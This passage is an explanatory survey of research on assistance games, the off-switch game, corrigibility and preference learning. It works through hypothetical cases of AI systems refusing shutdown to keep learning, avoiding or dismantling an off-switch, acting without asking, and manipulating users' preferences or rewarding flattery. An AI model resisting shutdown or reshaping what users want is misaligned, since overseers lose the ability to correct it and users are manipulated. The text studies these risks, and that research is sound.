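Planning is extremely hard when two players each have private information, because each must reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, only the person's goal is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except the person's goal. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every goal she might have. The coordinator then uses the person's action and the rule to update the probability of each goal. The best plan depends only on the current state and these probabilities.

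Researchers call such a problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It is easier than the general two-player problem but still hard. With 624 possible users and three actions, the coordinator would choose from 3⁶²⁴ rules in each round, a number with 298 digits. The players would also have to agree on the whole plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible.

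Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, instead let the two players learn to cooperate over many rounds, during which the person's preference can change. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one for how the person acts on each preference and one for how the machine responds to each action. Their efficient algorithms for the two players earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's reward.

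The proof relies on diminishing returns. For each preference, the person can pick the action that brings the best response. Adding a response to the machine's repertoire never hurts her, but it helps less the more responses the machine already has. Without prior coordination, the average shortfall below 63% shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code that links sequences of her actions to the machine's rules, halving the shortfall takes only four times as many. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that many problems thought to be intractable have fast randomised solutions.

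These results assume that the person follows her algorithm, that the machine sees the reward after each round, and that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose suggestions change what its user wants, and the team proves that learning has fundamental limits in that case. The guarantee also covers only total reward, not whether the machine would let the person stop it.

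### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce that question to a single decision. The machine has an action in mind whose value to the person is U, which she knows and the machine doesn't. It can

- act at once, bypassing her,
- propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the machine off, or
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

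A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. The value of waiting is then the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The machine's objective doesn't need to include obedience. Its only objective is to do what is good for her, and if she switches it off, the action would have been bad for her. The advantage of waiting is an example of the rule that free information can't lower expected value.

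Now suppose that she makes mistakes. The action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. The expected values are

- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- deferring: 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off. Deferring is then the best option if 10(p − ε) > 20p − 10, which simplifies to ε < 1 − p.

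| p | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 10% errors | Highest error rate tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

Suppose a machine believes its proposed action is right with probability p, and the human overseeing it misjudges such actions with probability ε. If wrongly acting and wrongly switching off are equally bad, the decision should go to whichever of the two is wrong less often. Acting without asking is wrong with probability 1 − p, so when p is above one half, the machine should defer to the human if ε is below 1 − p. When p is below one half, the machine's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, which is wrong with probability p, so it should defer if ε is below p.

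*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and to separate error rates for good and bad actions. If a bad action would lose 100 units of utility instead of 10, a machine that is 95% sure its action is good should defer to a human who errs up to 34% of the time, rather than 5%. A possible disaster therefore gives the machine more reason to defer, provided its calculation includes that possibility.

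The original paper assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. With a rationality parameter of 0.2, she would misjudge an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but would almost never allow one worth −100. Not everyone is that reliable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

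A designer might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less certain about a person's goals than the evidence warrants. In the team's simulations, this strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it gave too little weight to what it had observed about the person. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

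As the machine learns about the person, p moves towards 0 or 1 and the error the machine tolerates falls towards zero. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that a machine might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the further problem of *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation. A more capable machine could keep people away from the switch, study them until it had nothing useful left to learn, and then act on its conclusions.

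Suppose the user tries to switch off the travel assistant after a bad proposal. Shutting down is worth 0. The assistant accepts that the proposal was bad, but estimates that if it stays on and keeps learning, it will find a plan worth 8 to her. By that estimate, refusing to shut down has the higher expected value. She gains 8 if the assistant learns her true goal but may lose a great deal if it settles on a wrong one, and the assistant's estimate is 8 in both cases.

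*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, not about whether to make paperclips, so when people try to stop it, it asks them which colour they like and carries on.

Russell replies that this machine must have started with a prior that ruled out everything except coloured paperclips. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it could still learn. He also asks what harm a machine would do by staying on only to observe, if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it to stay on, so it has a reason to ask. A prior might also exclude the true reward function but include one so close that pursuing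 it gives people 99.9% of the possible value. Russell thinks people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more evidence worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises the average over the goals it still considers possible. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself beforehand. He expects that any learning rule people can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that didn't need correction, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

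Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the machine could settle on a wrong goal that no further evidence would correct. The results on unknown rationality and misspecification show that it could, but not that the outcome would usually be as disastrous as Yudkowsky expects. A goal that is 99.9% right in Russell's sense is safe by definition, because he measures the error by the value people receive. It is hard to know whether a given prior contains a goal that close and whether the machine would learn it.

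### When the prior excludes the truth

A programming mistake can remove a machine's incentive to defer from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and a safe action worth 1 to everyone. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the machine believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action even if an order to stop changes its beliefs about which kind of person it is serving.

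The person affected by the error loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers their average by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.45. With a switch that shuts the machine down whatever it believes, the person can average 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can find a way to do so.

Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, minor considerations determine its behaviour. It leaves the switch alone if interfering with it would lose slightly more than it gains, but takes the switch's parts if they are useful for something else.

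Milli and others, defending assistance games, propose that the machine test its model by obeying every order for a trial period and checking whether the model predicts those orders. If the model fails, the machine goes on obeying permanently. This would catch many wrong models, but Carey gives an example that it would miss. In the example, the machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person chooses the action with that name every time, so the model predicts every choice correctly and passes the test, and the machine then performs the bad version. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it, and thinks this could be feasible within an assistance game.

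### When the prior is only too low

Teaching can help if the true goal has a low but nonzero prior probability. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that a person building B would place a block at the side half the time. If its prior probability that she wants A is b, seeing her place a block there raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot completes B. Whenever the prior is below one third, a person who wants A has no move that stops the robot from completing B, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

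A person who wants B and knows that the robot is learning from her would put the block on top, because that removes any doubt. A robot that expects her to reason this way can treat a block at the side as a clear sign that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games where actions can reveal the goal in this way, one round of such reasoning reaches the best joint strategy. The person can then direct the robot to any goal, whatever it believed at first.

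The proof assumes that both players know the robot's prior and that the person chooses her actions with the robot's learning in mind. If she doesn't, the robot can do worse than an ordinary one. Suppose 20% of people want A, and those who want B choose between the side and the top at random. The ordinary robot always builds B and is wrong 20% of the time. The robot that expects teaching misreads half of the people who want B, so it is wrong 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot is still more responsive to the person, and so easier to control. They use "corrigible" in a narrower sense than in the off-switch debate, since being able to redirect a robot to another shape doesn't show that it would accept being switched off.

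### Repeated decisions, costly answers and missing information

Even with a correct prior, the off-switch result depends on the machine facing only one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. It learns that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which the other action might be good. The best policy is therefore to do nothing for one round and then propose the other action. Adding a "wait" button fixes this because the person can then reject a proposal without ending the game. If she chooses "off" instead, the machine can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to do.

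People also make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so the machine has more reason to overrule them. It could ask about one small step at a time, but answering each question takes effort. In the ±10 example at p = 0.95, a perfect answer adds only 0.5 on average, so the machine should act without asking if the effort of answering outweighs that gain. The post partly defends such machines, because most of those in its examples pause or gather information instead of carrying out the plan the person rejected. One commenter replies that a machine with an exactly correct model of the person's mistakes would cause few problems, and that the danger comes from a wrong model.

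Nor is a perfectly rational person enough if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0:

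| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs a program without asking, even though the user is rational.

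If the assistant can tell her which type of program it has, she can make every decision herself, and the expected value rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often. Their model has one round and no penalty for seeking feedback, so the reduced deference comes from the missing information alone.

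### Ranking obedience above the task

Some recent work builds obedience into the machine's preferences instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. A theorem by Thornley motivates this approach. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the theorem as applying to agents whose preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and concern only possible outcomes, not whether someone has manipulated the shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers the opposite, it will cause the button to be pressed. Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

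In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) connect this problem to assistance games. In their version, the person sends the machine her preferences between options, and the machine learns her utilities from them. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about those utilities instead of relying on a single best estimate.

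Benavoli and colleagues also show that forcing people to choose can weaken a machine's incentive to defer to them. Suppose a user can't say whether a cheaper trip would make up for missing a friend's birthday. If she has to pick, she may choose one option today and the other next week. A machine built on the assumption that she can rank everything will treat the reversal as an error, and so will give less weight to her judgment when she tries to switch it off. The paper therefore allows *incomplete preferences*, in which a person can prefer neither option without considering them equally good.

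For shutdown itself, they first assume that the person's preferences about the task and about obedience are independent, so that the two utilities can be added. If evading a shutdown instruction carries a penalty of 100, a task worth 150 justifies evading it, and a larger penalty only raises the task value needed. They propose a *lexicographic* ranking instead. The machine compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because no amount of task value adds up to the value of one act of obedience. The ranking must also depend on the instruction, because if shutting down were always best, the machine would press its own shutdown button.

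In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi uses a similar ranking: deference first, then preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact, and finally the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in one round of Garber and colleagues' game, where uncertainty alone was not enough to ensure this.

A strict ranking can leave a machine little time for work if it also covers small probabilities. Suppose that another hour of checking its connection would reduce the machine's chance of missing a shutdown instruction by one in a billion. It would have to spend that hour before doing any work, and keep checking for as long as that helped. The machine also has to recognise the instruction. If it confuses shutting down with some other action, as in Carey's example, it can rank obedience above everything else and still keep running.

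## Is inferring preferences the same as learning values?

The methods described so far treat a person's goal as a fixed quantity that an observer estimates. That works well enough for a traveller's trade-off between price and time. But there may be no single quantity that covers everything she cares about, and what she cares about may change while a system is measuring it.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

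*Narrow value learning* means finding out what a person wants in a particular task, such as booking a flight. *Ambitious value learning* means finding a reward function that captures everything she cares about, accurately enough for a system more capable than her to maximise it without limit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) attributes the distinction to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

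*What is ambitious value learning?* treats ambitious value learning as a way to define good behaviour rather than a practical method. The definition assumes unlimited computing power and data, including records of what a person would do if she were placed in any simulated world and given false memories of her life so far. A real system would have to act before its estimates had settled, in situations unlike those it had learned from.

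Even with unlimited data, a system can infer a person's reward function only if that function exists, covers every outcome and stays fixed. The system also needs a correct account of the person's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved it can't get from behaviour alone. One commenter on the essay adds that someone with different memories would be a different person with different values, so the simulations might not reveal any single reward function.

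Narrow value learning needs much less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize preference-based alignment but accept a single numerical reward for tasks such as travel planning or buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort or quality against cost. They add that the system should be limited in scope to reduce the damage a badly learned reward can do.

Adding up many narrow reward functions doesn't produce an ambitious one. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for arranging a beach holiday that its user asked for, and 4 for arranging a tour of six countries, which is harder to get right. If it maximises its total reward over the year, it gains 6 whenever it persuades her to ask for a beach holiday instead of a tour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference between histories with different sequences of requests. It would still do its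 best on each request but would have no incentive to influence which requests it receives. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

### Values that people never show

People never get the chance to act on most of what they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalisation problem*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had an occasion to show it. A music service can fill such gaps by comparing one listener with others. Such comparisons work less well for very personal circumstances, and not at all for events that have never happened. The problem grows as systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes.

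His solution relies on the fact that people value many things for their effects. Miriam values a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. In general, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference o makes to the expected value from another outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If vaccination has no value in itself, then

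V(vaccinated) = (−10 × 0.04) − (−10 × 0.10) = 0.6

A program that has learned this can also predict that a mask cutting her risk to 7% would be worth 0.3 to her, even if she has never worn one. If it had learned only that vaccination is worth 0.6, it could not predict what a mask would be worth to her.

De Font-Reaulx argues that standard IRL misses this structure because it would treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. But IRL already separates immediate reward from long-run value, as in the fare example. The difficulty is that Miriam's behaviour fits a reward for being vaccinated just as well as a reward for avoiding the flu. Her choice in a year when she knows the vaccine won't work could distinguish the two explanations.

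He also points out that people can predict the values of strangers. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. But he could have reached the same conclusion from the fact that hardly anyone wants one. Unprecedented catastrophes are better evidence for his view, since there are no past reactions to copy. But reactions to them are easy to predict, because a catastrophe harms almost everything people care about. It is much harder to predict what someone would think of a new drug that lengthened life but dulled the memory. The formula gives an answer only if the program already has an estimate of how much that person values a longer life and a good memory.

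The formula also uses the person's beliefs, which may be false. If Miriam wrongly thinks that the vaccine raises her risk to 15%, the vaccine's value to her is −0.5, instead of the 0.6 it would be with the true figures. Her dislike of the flu is the same in both calculations. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value a system should act on, and gives the example of a smoker who would quit if he understood the risks.

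### Options that people can't rank

Adding up impacts requires a common scale for everything a person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one always exists. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Her preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor likes both equally.

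To see the difference, suppose that moving now comes with an extra €100. If the two options had been exactly equal, she would now prefer to move. If she still can't rank them, no utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to assign staying the same number as moving without the €100 and the same number as moving with it, even though she prefers moving with the money to moving without it.

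Defenders of utility functions reply that other people could exploit her. She might trade the move with €100 for staying, and then trade staying for the move without the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that she can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the move without the money, because she has already given up the move with €100. Incomplete preferences therefore need not be irrational.

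Most comparison data can't record such preferences, which Benavoli and colleagues consider a flaw in the alignment procedure from the start.

### Preferences formed while choosing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences derive from several more basic standards. In their account, a person judges the options by each standard separately, weighs how much each one matters on that occasion, and then decides. Her choice alone doesn't show which standards mattered, so it is a poor guide to what she would choose in a new situation.

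Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how stable such choices are. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight facts such as the number of child dependants and the years spent waiting. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each, over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

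These reversals could occur even if nobody's values changed. A Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed gap of 2 between the options would depart from her usual answer 12% of the time, and more often if the gap were smaller. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that values changed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

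Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. An assistant should follow their later answers in the first case and perhaps their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

### Standards for a role

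Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, rather than follow individual preferences, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, wouldn't assume that it knows what the user wants, and would leave hard choices to her. It would let her values change without manipulating her, and would refuse to harm others. If she asked about emigrating, it would explain the likely consequences without pretending to know which option was better.

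They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so the comparisons are evidence about a standard. Most of the statistical problems remain, because raters can still make mistakes, disagree or lack information. An assistant also still has to infer its user's preferences to help her, although satisfying them is no longer its only aim.

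*Position* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but objects that negotiation may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum, which would overrule many actual preferences and so would need a justification other than counting preferences.

### When the system changes what people want

Current methods for fine-tuning language models still treat preferences as static, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when preferences change, and when the AI system itself can change them.

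In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob as he is now values each day of being left alone at 10 and each day of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value them at −100 and 100. Over ten days, the totals are:

| Whose judgement counts | Leave him alone every day | Show conspiracy theories every day |
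|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

By the first standard the system should leave Bob alone, and by the other two it should convert him.

Suppose Diana is tired on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give this example exactly the same numbers and rules of change as Bob's. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone but that the trainer may nudge Diana, and a standard that uses only those numbers and rules cannot give both answers.

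More data about Bob's and Diana's preferences wouldn't help, because the example already assumes the system has accurate information about what each version of them wants and how its own actions change them. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might capture the difference, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice.

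The totals also depend on both versions of Bob using the same scale. If the conspiracy theorist's values were a tenth as large, showing him the theories would score −10 under the second standard, so the system should leave him alone.

The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either allows influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious. One standard lets the system act only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob but also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Judging everything by the person's initial wishes can also fail. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served only his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

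Planning less far ahead isn't a general solution either. It can remove the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefit of converting him comes only later. But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets immediate attention but reduces trust afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the second standard. They compare RLHF to the third because raters judge an answer after reading it, and training can therefore reward flattery that wins them over. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting circularity, in which a system that helps form preferences also helps produce the data it learns from.

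### The statistical case against imitating behaviour

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues against training a model to match observed human behaviour before its release. The paper recommends training the model on explicit principles instead, or changing it afterwards, either by applying such principles or by inspecting how the model makes decisions and correcting what looks wrong.

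Their main argument comes from survey statistics. The people who supply the data may differ from those the system will serve, some may refuse to answer, and others may tend to agree or to pick the first option. Larger samples reduce random error but not these biases. If 70% of raters are price-minded but only 50% of future users are, a million ratings will give a very precise estimate of the wrong figure. People also react to the systems that learn from them, so a language model's earlier answers may affect what raters consider a good one.

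Rodemann and colleagues give the example of transitivity, which people often accept as a rule but break in their choices. They see such choices as oversights that a machine shouldn't imitate, and describe a method that fills in the preferences that follow from the answers so far and never asks about those pairs.

The axiom guarantees that the inferred ranking is consistent, but not that it is correct. Take the traveller who chooses flight 1 over flight 2, flight 2 over flight 3, and flight 3 over flight 1. If the program asks about the first two pairs, it infers that she likes flight 1 best. If it asks about the last two, it infers that she likes flight 2 best. The order of the questions therefore determines which flight the program ranks first.

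Their other example compares two ways of choosing each next word with the language model GPT-2 XL. A method called DoubleExp scored higher than contrastive search on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing (87.2 to 82.8). Contrastive search scored higher on QText, which is based on coherence and variety (89.7 to 82.2). Human evaluators also preferred contrastive search, and 66% of them found its text more coherent.

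The result is a good reason not to equate imitating people with pleasing them. It is weaker evidence for relying on principles rather than observation, because the human evaluators' judgements are themselves observations. The researchers trusted what people said about the texts more than a sample of what people write. Explicit principles also leave much to learn from data. An assistant that assumes its user's preferences are transitive, for instance, still has to learn whether the user prefers the cheap flight.

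### Replies to the critics

The simplest defence of inferring preferences is that they are a workable approximation of values. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on human preferences has made smaller language models perform well on clearly defined tasks. For a single booking, it hardly matters that the user's taste for comfort will change over ten years, or that she couldn't rank comfort against political freedom. This argument supports narrow value learning, but offers little support for a system that would optimise one estimate of her preferences across her whole life.

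Another reply is to let the system consider more kinds of goals, such as ones that give each option a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose a cheap trip is worth between 1 and 3 to the user, a trip to a friend's wedding between 2 and 4, and a third trip at most 0.5. The assistant can discard the third trip but can't rank the other two. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to such proposals, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values like liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It argues that no weighting can resolve every conflict between them without sacrificing something that matters. Ranges don't resolve the conflict either, but they let an assistant recognise it and show the user both trips. A system that has to act without consulting her still needs some way to choose.

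A system could also try to infer what a person would conclude after careful thought. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models this with the principle that the value she gives an option now should equal the value she expects to give it after more thought. Suppose she values a trip at 5 and staying home at 4. After thinking, she is equally likely to value the trip at 8 or 2, and will still value home at 4. If she decides now, she chooses the trip and expects a value of 5. If she thinks first, she will choose the trip if she values it at 8 and home otherwise, for an expected value of (8 + 4)/2 = 6, so thinking is worth 1. The principle fails for someone who knows that trips always appeal to her less the next morning. An assistant that noticed this pattern would have a reason to give her first reactions less weight.

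This approach handles changes that come from learning or better reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it doesn't help when someone's values drift or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones.

A commenter on the ambitious value learning essay suggests starting with the smaller question of how a person wants to live while she works out her values. The system would help her live that way and learn the rest from what she then concluded. The reply is that this relies on what people say about how they want to live, and they can be wrong about that too. Her conclusions might also depend on which arguments she heard. If so, a system that chose those arguments would influence the values it was trying to infer.
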